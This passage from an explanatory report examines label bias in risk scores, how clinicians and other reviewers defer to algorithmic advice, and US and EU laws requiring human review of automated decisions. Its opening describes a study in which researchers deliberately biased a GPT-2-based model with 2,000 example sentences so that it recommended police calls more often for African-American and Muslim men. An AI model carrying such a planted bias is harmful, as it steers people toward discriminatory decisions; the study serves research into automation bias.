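Some participants received no advice, and others received advice from one of two language models. One model was equally likely to suggest calling the police for every group, and the other was much more likely to suggest it for African-American and Muslim men. The researchers built the second model from an early system called GPT-2 and needed only 2,000 short example sentences to bias it. The advice was worded either as an instruction to call for police help or as a flag that the call involved a risk of violence.

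The table gives the odds of calling the police for African-American men relative to White men, and for Muslim men relative to men whose religion the summary did not mention. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Participants and men described | No advice | Biased instruction | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African-American men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians, Muslim men | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
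| Non-experts, African-American men | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts, Muslim men | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

For example, if clinicians called the police for 30% of White men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police for about 40% of African-American men in the same situation. The four figures for biased instructions are statistically significant and the others are not. Clinical training did not significantly reduce the effect.

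The flags preserved fair decisions largely because people ignored them. Among non-experts, neither model's flags had a significant effect. Clinicians were more likely to call the police when the unbiased model raised a flag (an odds ratio of 1.57) but not when the biased one did (0.87). Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians found the biased model unreasonable because it recommended the police so often. If so, they were reacting to the number of flags, which can be normal even when a score with label bias flags the wrong people.

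The advantage of flags is also less certain for some comparisons than it appears in the table. By a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals, chance could explain the difference between 1.54 and 1.12 for clinicians' decisions about African-American men. The evidence is firmer for Muslim men, and for the general finding that people follow instructions more than flags. Adam and colleagues also warn that stating a man's race or religion outright may not trigger the prejudices that a name, accent or photograph would.

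A risk score is more a flag than an instruction until an institution ties an action to it. Judges in Kentucky changed their decisions when the state tied an action to its scores.

### How much of a score's bias gets through

Psychologists measure the influence of advice by comparing a person's first estimate with their final one. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, give the standard formula:

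weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which the average weight was about 0.3, and a study of general practitioners using AI to assess cancer risk in which it was about 0.54.

The same formula shows how much of a score's error survives review. If w is the weight that a reviewer gives to the score, then

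final error = (1 − w) × reviewer's own error + w × score's error

If a score understates a patient's illness by 1.5 conditions, a doctor whose own estimate is right will still end up 0.45 conditions too low after giving the score a weight of 0.3, and 0.81 too low with a weight of 0.54. If the doctor's own estimate is one condition too low, the same weights give final errors of 1.15 and 1.27. In all four cases, review reduces the score's error but doesn't eliminate it. To eliminate it, the doctor would have to form an accurate estimate and ignore the score, or know which way the score errs and adjust for it.

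Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's predictions. The predictions improved their performance overall and influenced their final estimates nearly as much as their own first estimates did. This influence grew when the experts had to work quickly.

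The experiment found an automation bias rate of about 7%, counting cases in which an expert changed a correct first estimate to follow wrong advice from the AI. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. Experts with more experience, or more confidence in their unaided estimates, relied on the AI less.

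The study measures deference to wrong advice in general, because it did not compare groups of patients. Its 7% may also be a poor guide to how often reviewers would accept a biased score, because it measures how often experts abandoned a correct judgement they had already formed. A doctor who knows little about a patient before seeing a low spending score would not have formed one.

In many real systems, reviewers don't record their own estimate before seeing the tool's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Staff see its assessment, then press one button to confirm it or another to modify it. They agree with it 96.8% of the time. They might have reached most of the same conclusions alone, so this figure doesn't prove that they defer to the tool. Because they see the tool's assessment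 first, there is no record of what they would have decided without it.

The calculation above also assumes that reviewers give every recommendation the same weight. But *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) found that the 292 participants in an online prediction task were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate. Letting them adjust the recommendations made the final decisions less accurate. Participants preferred an algorithm to an equally accurate human 66% of the time, and the preference rose by 7 percentage points if they could monitor and adjust its recommendations.

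One possible reason is that cases that are hard for an algorithm are often hard for people too. This could be a serious problem for spending scores, because the largest errors probably involve patients who have had the least care, and their doctors may know the least about them.

### Warnings about error

Warning people about AI error can make them more careful, though it seems to work only in part. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments about a fictional disease. Participants judged whether a tissue sample contained more dark or light cells, with an AI's recommendation displayed above it. The AI was always right except on samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light cells, where it was always wrong and anyone who looked carefully could see the mistake.

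The first experiment involved 175 students. Some read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some read nothing about its accuracy. They then classified 60 samples with the AI and 25 without it. The table shows how often they misclassified the samples the AI got wrong.

| What the students read | Errors with the AI | Errors after the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|
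| 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |

The two messages described the same accuracy, but only the one about errors led to significantly fewer mistakes than no message, and only in the later part of the assisted stage. The differences after the AI was removed could be due to chance. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be wrong or biased also reduced mistakes. In the third, people who read the warning still made more mistakes than people who had no AI.

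Students who read nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated its error rate at 22%, closer to the true rate of 17% than either informed group. They still followed its mistakes most often. Knowing how often an AI is wrong is little help to someone who cannot tell which cases it gets wrong. Similarly, a notice that a care programme's score "may be biased" would not tell a doctor which patients' scores are too low.

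In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making the same mistakes without it. If the same happens in hospitals, doctors who use a biased score for years could gradually lose the independent judgement that makes them useful as reviewers.

### Fairness explanations in parole decisions

The heatmaps in the diagnosis experiment showed which parts of its input a model had used. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) instead told people directly how biased a model was supposed to be and against whom. They asked 48 Americans without relevant expertise to grant or deny parole to fictional candidates. The participants decided alone, with the model's recommendations, and with the recommendations plus a chart of the model's supposed ethnic bias.

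The researchers gave Black and White candidates matching criminal histories and balanced the recommendations across groups, so the advice was not biased. They used a random number generator to make the charts. For each participant, they measured the gap between the shares of Black and White candidates denied parole, regardless of which group was denied more often. The average gap fell from 27.1 percentage points when participants decided alone to 14.4 when they had charts.

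However, participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the charts. Because the measure ignores direction, chance differences do not cancel out, and they are larger with fewer decisions. The last column of the table shows the average gap for someone who ignored race and tossed a coin for every candidate.

| Condition | Decisions per person | Reported gap (points) | Gap from coin tosses (points) |
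|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27.1 | 27.3 |
| With AI | 16 | 18.8 | 19.6 |
| With AI and fairness chart | 32 | 14.4 | 14.0 |

Chance alone would produce almost exactly the reported improvement. Daish and colleagues write that a simulation they ran beforehand found no significant effect of the unequal numbers, but that is hard to reconcile with these figures. The charts did not change overall accuracy, which was about 60% throughout, or significantly change how often people agreed with the AI. Fairness explanations may still help, but this experiment is not good evidence that they do.

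### When people ignore advice

Outside the laboratory, experts sometimes pay very little attention to a score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 19,545 real applications to a highly selective US university in 2022. Admissions officers saw each application with a score from 1 to 10, which used the university's past decisions to predict the applicant's chance of admission. The researchers built two similarly accurate models and randomly chose which one's score to display. The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants, by an average of about two points.

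The university admitted about 4.4% of applicants when the officers saw the higher of two conflicting scores, compared with 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference is not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a difference of about one percentage point. Because the university admitted so few applicants, a difference of that size would mean that seeing the higher score raised an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

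The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university presented the score as a rough guide with no cut-off. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the officers ignored the score or used it but discounted small differences. They also cite a randomised trial of student advising at Georgia State University, which estimated that advisers plausibly based about two thirds of their interventions on information the algorithm lacked.

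Independence of this kind can protect people from a biased score, but it can also lead reviewers to reject a good one. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) use this example in *What is Human in Judgment?* to argue that ignoring correct advice can be as harmful as accepting wrong advice.

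Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 people of similar age and education from the general public in nine countries. Participants identified a military target, then received advice and could change their answer. The cadets were better at judging when to trust an algorithm. Their training may be the reason, but people who choose a military academy may differ from the public in other ways.

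The benefit of deciding independently of a biased score depends on the reviewer's own errors. In the formula above, a reviewer who ignores the score replaces its error with their own. Participants in the crisis hotline experiment showed no bias when they decided alone, so ignoring the model made their decisions fairer. Doctors in the US care programme also departed from the score, but the patients they enrolled were no sicker than patients chosen at random from those with the same scores would have been.

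### Planted bias and label bias

In most of these experiments, participants could have found the error by examining the case itself. An X-ray contradicted the diagnosis, for example, or a sample visibly had more light cells than dark ones. Reviewers can't detect label bias this way, because the $7,500 predicted for the patient from group B looks ordinary on its own.

The experiments may therefore overestimate how well reviewers would correct label bias. If clinicians follow a model when test results contradict it, we should not expect them to reject one that seems consistent with the patient's file. However, the planted errors were often cruder than those of a real score. A model that diagnoses pneumonia in everyone over 80 will distort a diagnosis more than a spending score that is somewhat too low, so the 11-point loss of accuracy may overstate the expected harm per decision.

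None of these experiments tests a proxy label directly. The admissions experiment comes closest, because its scores predicted past admissions rather than merit or later success. But both models were trained on the same kind of decision. If the university had undervalued some applicants in the past, both scores could share that bias, and comparing them would not show whether officers corrected it. The parole experiment treated a proxy label as the truth, because it judged answers against recorded reoffending.

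A direct test would show doctors the same patients with scores from one of two models. The models would be identical except that one was trained to predict spending and the other illness. Researchers would then compare the doctors' choices with the results of medical examinations that neither model had used. A third group of doctors would see the spending score and be told which patients it underrates and by how much. If only this group corrected the score, the main obstacle would be that doctors do not know about the bias, and a hospital could tell them. If this group also followed the score, automation bias would be a more likely explanation.

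## Laws that require a person to review the decision

More than a dozen US states now restrict how health insurers use automated tools, and most of their laws require a qualified person to make or approve a denial. The federal government has imposed a similar rule on Medicare Advantage plans, and European law has limited fully automated decisions since 2018. Whether such a law can correct label bias depends on who must review the decision, what they must look at, whether they may depart from the score, and whether anyone must test what the score predicts. Legislators have focused mostly on the reviewer's qualifications and have paid very little attention to the label.

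### Denials in Medicare Advantage

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, wrote the rule that many states later copied. Since January 2024, it has required Medicare Advantage plans to base each decision about medical necessity on Medicare's coverage criteria and on the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes (current text in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations). It has also required a licensed physician or other health professional with relevant expertise to review any decision that the plan expects to deny on medical grounds, before the plan issues the denial (section reproduced on the legal website FindLaw).

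CMS applied these requirements to algorithms in a memo to insurers, *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024). Plans may use algorithms to help make decisions, but the AAMC, which represents US medical schools and teaching hospitals, quotes a passage ruling out any algorithm that decides coverage from "a larger data set" instead of the patient's own records. A medical director would therefore break the rule by ending someone's rehabilitation because similar patients usually leave by day 17, but not by reading the chart and reaching the same conclusion, even if a 17-day forecast had affected how they read it.

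CMS also wrote in the memo that before using a tool, plans "should" make sure it does not perpetuate or worsen bias, as the trade publication Becker's reported in *CMS issues AI guidance for Medicare Advantage plans*. In November 2024 the agency proposed a binding rule that plans provide services equitably, whether people or automated systems make the decisions. It left this out of the final rule in April 2025 and said it might return to the subject later, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Medicare Advantage plans therefore have to review denials, but no Medicare rule specifically requires them to test what a tool predicts.

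Most of the public evidence about naviHealth, including the 1% target for 2023, comes from before the rule took effect. But the inspector general's figures for admission to skilled nursing facilities come from June 2024, five months afterward. By law, a qualified professional should already have reviewed each of those denials, yet insurers reversed about one in six of them on appeal.

The rule also applies only to coverage decisions. A patient left off the list for extra nursing because of a low cost score has not requested anything, so no insurer has denied a request and nobody has to review the case.

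### State laws before and after 2026

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. Under the law, only a licensed physician, or another licensed provider competent in the clinical issues involved, can deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The Kansas researchers list four conditions for any AI or algorithm used in the process. It must draw on the patient's own clinical history, treat patients "fairly and equitably", be open to state inspection, and undergo periodic reviews of its accuracy and results.

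Illinois passed a law in 2024 that allows only a "clinical peer" to deny care as medically unnecessary and forbids insurers to rely solely on an automated process, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas followed in 2025. Arizona requires a health care provider to review a claim or request independently before the insurer denies it. Maryland requires any AI tool to take account of the patient's history and circumstances, and lets the state audit the tool.

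The Texas law is the strictest of these. It prohibits insurers from using AI to make adverse decisions about medical necessity, limits AI to administrative support and fraud detection, and lets the insurance commissioner inspect a tool at any time. The fraud exception is unfortunate because records of past investigations can also be biased labels.

The table shows the laws passed in 2026. It draws on *AI health insurance laws* (2026) by RISE, an industry organisation, and *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026), a review by lawyers at Holland & Knight. Downcoding means paying a claim at a lower-paying billing code than the one the doctor submitted.

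| State | Start date | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | 1 June 2026 | Insurers report denials every quarter, including whether they used AI |
| Washington | 11 June 2026 | A licensed professional makes every denial on medical grounds; insurers report how many AI-assisted denials they issue |
| Indiana | 1 July 2026 | A health professional reviews the medical record before an insurer downcodes a claim on the basis of AI |
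| Iowa | 1 July 2026 | A qualified reviewer makes the final decision and explains any denial in writing |
| Alabama | 1 October 2026 | Insurers base decisions on the patient's own history and certify each year that they guard against discrimination and monitor accuracy |
| Colorado | 1 January 2027 | A qualified professional reviews denials; insurers audit the tool's accuracy and avoid discriminatory use |
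| Georgia | 1 January 2027 | A licensed provider reviews and approves every denial |
| Utah | 1 January 2027 | Professionals use independent medical judgement; insurers disclose their use of AI and publish denial statistics |
| Illinois | 1 January 2028 | A person reviews every decision to downcode a claim |

As of early December 2026, the laws in the first five rows are in force, but they are so new that researchers have had little chance to study their effects. The reports in Maryland and Washington should eventually make this easier, and Maryland's commissioner can investigate an insurer whose denials rise sharply. But as Silverboard and colleagues describe them, Maryland's reports cover the number of denials, the type of service and whether the insurer used AI. They could show whether an insurer denied more care after buying a tool, but not whether it wrongly denied more care to one group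 than to another.

### What counts as signing off

In KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*, Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, objected that most of the state legislation he had seen would require a person to sign off on AI's proposed decision but did not specify what that means. He argued that insurers cannot tell how much review is enough, and that over time people tend to get lazy and approve whatever the computer suggests.

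Cigna's doctors reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial made through its PxDx system. Because they were licensed and did approve the denials, an insurer could argue that a process like this complies with a law that requires only a licensed provider's approval. A law that defines AI narrowly might not apply to PxDx at all, since Cigna says the system does not use AI and its chief executive has told Congress that AI is "never used for a denial". KFF also notes that many of the laws cover only judgements about medical necessity and may leave out administrative decisions, such as whether a plan excludes a treatment.

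Schwarcz's criticism applies less to some newer laws. Utah's will require professionals to reach their own medical judgement, "separate from and not dictated by" AI recommendations, in Silverboard and colleagues' words. Indiana's requires someone to review the patient's medical record, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds. An inspector could check whether a reviewer opened the record and for how long. It is much harder to check whether the reviewer's judgement was independent, because a reviewer who agrees with the tool may have followed it or reached the same conclusion alone. An insurer could provide better evidence of independence by having reviewers record a view before they see the tool's output, but none of these states appears to require that.

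Laws against using AI as the sole basis for a denial may also have little effect on what insurers do now. In a survey of 93 companies by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents state regulators, 68% of those selling individual health insurance used or were exploring AI to approve requests for prior authorization, but only 12% to deny them. A tool that only approves requests can still harm patients whose requests it doesn't approve, because they face a delay and a stricter review. If the tool was trained on records that understate one group's need, that group will face the delay and stricter review more often, even though a person makes every denial.

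### Individual evidence and accuracy checks

Requiring insurers to consider individual circumstances is a good remedy for forecasts that ignore a patient's complications, but it does much less about label bias, which can arise even when every input is individual. Impact Pro used each patient's own records and was still biased, because it predicted spending. Silverboard and colleagues write that Alabama's law requires insurers to certify that their AI does not rely on group datasets. Taken literally, this would prohibit every predictive model, since all of them learn from groups of past cases, even if their inputs are individual. RISE describes a weaker requirement, that insurers not decide from group data alone, which is easier to reconcile with a law that permits AI.

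Accuracy checks have a similar weakness, because someone has to decide what the tool's output should match. Suppose groups A and B each submit 1,000 requests for care that an insurer ought to approve. Past reviewers wrongly denied 50 requests from A and 100 from B, whose medical files contained less information. The insurer trains a tool to predict its reviewers' decisions, and the tool reproduces every one. Measured against those decisions, the tool is 100% accurate for both groups, although it wrongly denies twice as many requests from B as from A.

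Requirements to apply a tool fairly, like those in California, Colorado and Washington, could lead to a better test if a regulator read them as requiring equal error rates. But an insurer could argue that it applies a tool fairly by using the same tool and cut-off for everyone. The hospital that used Impact Pro applied the same cut-off to everyone.

State laws therefore meet only some of the conditions for correcting a biased score. They require a qualified person to review denials, and many require that person to consider evidence about the patient. None appears to require insurers to tell reviewers which patients a tool underrates, to allow a minimum time for each case, or to drop performance targets like naviHealth's.

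### Patients outside the state laws

These laws may not protect most Americans who get insurance through an employer. Many employers "self-insure", meaning they pay for their workers' care themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan. KFF explains that the federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) exempts these plans from most state insurance laws and would probably override state rules on AI in claims review. Two colleagues could therefore receive the same denial from the same insurer, and the state's law might protect only the one whose plan is not self-insured. State insurance laws generally do not apply to Medicare Advantage either, so they do not cover the patients in the nH Predict lawsuits.

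ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of every claim, but the Department of Labor has not explained what this means when a plan uses AI. The department has used the requirement against automation at least once. According to KFF, the department accused a large claims administrator of denying claims in bulk without judging medical necessity for each patient. The settlement set up a fund to compensate people whose claims the company had improperly denied. The case is a rare example of a regulator winning compensation for patients over a lack of human review, although the system may not have used AI and the case was not about bias.

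In Medicaid managed care, federal rules require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make any denial, but do not mention AI. Many insurers also promised in 2025 that medical professionals would review all clinical denials of prior authorization, but the pledge is voluntary.

The federal government could override these state laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "excessive" regulation. *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform*, published by the National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, argues that an executive order cannot override state laws in this way but may frighten states into weakening them. Carmel Shachar, a health policy scholar at Harvard Law School, told KFF Health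 News that a challenge to the order would probably succeed, because the power to override state law generally comes from Congress.

Congress has considered overriding state AI laws several times. A proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation failed in 2025. A House draft in June 2026 included a three-year ban on state laws "related to AI development", according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A Senate draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The state laws remain in force unless Congress passes such a bill or a court strikes them down. Even if Congress passed a ban worded like the House draft, a law about which doctor must review a denial might still apply, because it regulates how insurers use AI, not how companies develop it.

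### Human review in Medicare's WISeR pilot

Since January 2026 the federal government has run its own test of AI with mandatory human review in traditional Medicare. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, private technology companies review requests for more than a dozen kinds of treatment, such as steroid injections in the spine and electrical nerve stimulators. The pilot covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington and should last until the end of 2031. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal.

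The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves when they refuse a request. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several protections against wrongful refusals. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician. CMS audits the companies' decisions and cuts the pay of those that are slow or inaccurate. A company also loses its payment if a patient or doctor wins an appeal.

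The threat of losing payment when a refusal is overturned on appeal is a weak deterrent if few people appeal. In Medicare Advantage in 2024, appeals overturned about 9% of prior authorization denials. If the same proportion applied here, a company that refused 1,000 valid requests would keep its payment for about 910 of them. Resubmissions might correct many more, since they are simpler than a formal appeal. Audits are more promising, because CMS can examine refusals that nobody challenged and compare them with Medicare's published criteria instead of with past spending or past denials. But CMS's descriptions include no requirement that the companies test for differences between groups.

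The review process had problems almost from the start. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the programme's records and released about 1,000 pages in September. Cohen (2026), writing for the group in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, says they show widespread delays and denials and reports of patient harm. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026) describes CMS warnings to four of the six companies, found in a later batch of records. The New Jersey company had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three. CMS told the company in Washington that its denial patterns raised questions about whether it was following the programme's guidance.

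Hanson points out that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. They show a regulator supervising the reviewers, which most laws on human review do not provide for. The New Jersey company said it had fixed most causes of its backlog, and the Arizona company said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review.

*Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026) reports quick, significant declines in use of the targeted treatments, and *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) gives the figures. Over the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% relative to other states and the other targeted treatments by about 20%, with no significant change in treatments outside the pilot. The data included patients who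 were not in Medicare, so the fall among Medicare patients may have been larger.

These treatments often have little value, so the decline may have spared many patients a pointless procedure. The figures do not show how many of the patients who went without treatment would have benefited, or how many had doctors who never submitted a request. If a doctor doesn't submit a request because of the paperwork, no clinician at the company sees the case, and the requirement to review refusals cannot help that patient.

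WISeR's future is uncertain. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before it began. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. The temporary spending law that keeps the programme running expires on 11 December 2026, which gives opponents another chance to end it.

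### Rules aimed at the tool

Some rules require organisations to examine the tool as well as the individual decision. The most direct federal example is a 2024 regulation under the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health funding from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". Since May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination.

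This rule covers clinical decisions that the laws on denials miss, and it could apply to a score that allocates extra nursing. But the duty to identify risky tools is based on their inputs, and label bias comes from what a tool predicts. Impact Pro used age and sex, so a hospital would have had to identify it as risky. If the hospital then looked for race among the inputs, it would not have found it and might have concluded that the tool posed no racial risk. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but someone would have to discover the bias first.

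Colorado took a broader approach in a 2021 law that bars insurers from using outside consumer data, or models based on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate. The first regulations under the law, which took effect for life insurers in November 2023, require companies to report how they review their models and to set up a system for managing the risks. Similar regulations for health and car insurers were due to start in October 2025. Outside data includes credit scores and shopping habits, so an insurer might argue that the law doesn't cover scores built entirely from its own past claims, such as Impact Pro or a fraud score trained on its own investigations.

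The NAIC's model bulletin, adopted in 2023, covers AI in every type of state-regulated insurance, including claims, fraud detection and pricing. KFF reports that at least 25 states had issued guidance based on it by April 2026. The bulletin tells insurers to put controls on their AI systems and reminds them that existing laws against unfair discrimination apply. Regulators can ask how a company developed, tested and audited a model, including one it bought from a contractor.

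A regulator with these powers could ask State Farm what its screening tools predict and how often they flag customers in different neighbourhoods, without first proving anything in court. The usefulness of these powers depends largely on whether the regulator asks. The bulletin mainly sets out what regulators expect under existing law, and an insurer can meet the bulletin's testing expectations by checking predictions against the same records that produced the bias.

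### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still contest the decision, give their side of the story and demand that a human intervene.

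The word "solely" creates a loophole, since an organisation could avoid the rule by having an employee approve every output. To close it, European data protection authorities say in their guidance that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union closed another loophole in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-scoring company. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information, arguing that the details were a trade secret and that the lender had decided on the loan. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make a contract. Otherwise neither company would have had to answer for the decision, because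 the lender did not know how the score worked and SCHUFA had not refused the loan.

This test is much better suited to label bias than a test of whether a person was involved, because it depends on how much the score influenced the result. A medical director who ended cover whenever a forecast ran out would almost certainly count as drawing strongly on a score, while the staff in Allegheny County probably would not, since they departed from theirs so often.

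The test is hard to apply between these extremes. Reviewers who agree with a score 95% of the time may be following it, or may be reaching the same conclusions from the same evidence. A court would need to know what they would have decided without the score. Researchers use randomised experiments to find this out.

Some courts have looked closely at what reviewers did. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's decisions to lock drivers out of their accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber had not shown their involvement was more than symbolic, and treated several of the decisions as automated. Uber had to provide evidence of meaningful review, which addresses much of Schwarcz's complaint about American laws.

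Neither ruling required anyone to test the label. A GDPR recital, which guides interpretation but is not binding by itself, calls for sound statistical methods and for measures to prevent discriminatory effects. But a bank can give a rejected applicant a careful human review and still use a score that underrates similar applicants.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI according to risk, gives the most detailed description of human oversight. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

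Awareness may not help much. In a European Commission experiment, professionals who had received a warning still followed a discriminatory system as readily as others followed a fair one. Article 14 does not require evidence that overseers catch errors, so a company could comply by training its staff without measuring their performance.

The Act's rules on data come closer to dealing with label bias. Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for possible biases that could lead to discrimination. They must also state their assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". A developer who wrote "we assume that spending measures need" would have stated the assumption that misled users of Impact Pro. The Act does not prescribe a test for such assumptions, but a regulator who saw an assumption in writing could ask for the evidence behind it.

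High-risk uses include credit scoring, public bodies' decisions about eligibility for benefits and health care, and the pricing of life and health insurance. The list does not clearly include a private insurer's decision to deny a particular claim. The requirements were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, backed a new date of 2 December 2027. Evidence on how well Article 14 works in practice will therefore not be available for some time.

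### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that most assume people can do things that the evidence suggests they cannot, such as recognising a tool's mistakes and correcting its biases.

Green argues that human oversight often fails, and that promising it makes a flawed tool seem acceptable, so agencies adopt tools they might otherwise have rejected. The promise also lets agencies and their suppliers blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their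 proposed form of oversight works, and win public approval before they begin.

The health care cases give this argument considerable support. Optum defended Impact Pro by saying that doctors made the final decision, although the doctors had corrected little or none of its bias. CMS likewise lists human review first among the safeguards for WISeR, in which companies earn money by refusing requests.

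The child welfare evidence is less favourable to Green. Staff in Allegheny County greatly reduced the racial gap in the scores, and teams in the Colorado trial seem to have protected children better with a score than without one. People can sometimes oversee a tool well, so Green's demand for evidence about each form of oversight is more convincing than a general presumption that oversight fails. His claim that oversight rules lead agencies to adopt bad tools is hard to test. Without such rules, some agencies might have rejected the tools, but others might have used them with no review.

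### Reasons for review other than bias

There would be good reasons to keep human reviewers even if they never corrected label bias. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that, besides correcting errors, people can justify a decision, take responsibility for it, slow the process down, and protect the dignity of those it affects.

A reviewer can consider facts that no model has. A forecast may be right for most people with a broken hip but wrong for a woman whose only bathroom is up a flight of stairs. Correcting her case does not reduce the average gap between groups, but it may determine whether she can go home safely. A law that requires reviewers to read clinical notes is valuable for this reason alone.

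Review also makes an appeal more useful. A patient can contest a written reason much more easily than a score. If a denial says that they no longer need daily therapy, for example, they can submit a therapist's notes saying that they do. Iowa's requirement that denials name the criteria behind them therefore helps patients appeal, whether or not it changes the initial decision.

Finally, a named professional can be held responsible. A doctor who approves denials without reading the files could lose their licence, and an insurer that promises members a physician's judgement may have to defend that promise in court, as in the lawsuits against UnitedHealth and Cigna. Green's warning about blame applies here too. It is fair to hold a doctor responsible for ignoring a chart, but not for failing to correct a label bias that the company never tested for or disclosed.

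## Changing the label and redesigning the review

Most laws on human review do not address the label. An organisation can try to correct label bias by changing what the score predicts, or by keeping the score and changing how people review it. Researchers have tested new labels on real patient records, though mostly in simulations. They have tested redesigned reviews much less, and apparently never on a score known to have label bias.

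### The manufacturer's repair

After the maker of Impact Pro confirmed the bias in its own national data, it worked with Obermeyer and colleagues on a repair. They kept the same patients, inputs and training process, and still left out race. They changed only the label, replacing future cost with an index that combined health and cost. Black patients' excess of 48,772 active chronic conditions, compared with White patients with the same scores, fell to 7,758, so the repair removed

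(48,772 − 7,758) / 48,772 = 84%

of the measured bias.

The earlier example of groups A and B shows why a mixed label leaves some bias behind. The health system spends $2,000 per condition on patients in A and $1,500 in B. Suppose an index gives a weight of w to the number of conditions and 1 − w to spending, counted in units of $2,000. A patient from A with n conditions has an index of n. A patient from B with n conditions has an index of

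w × n + (1 − w) × 0.75n = (0.75 + 0.25w) × n

If the programme admits anyone with an index of 4.5 or more, patients need this many conditions to get in:

| Weight on health | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cost only) | 4.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 0.2 |
| 1 (health only) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

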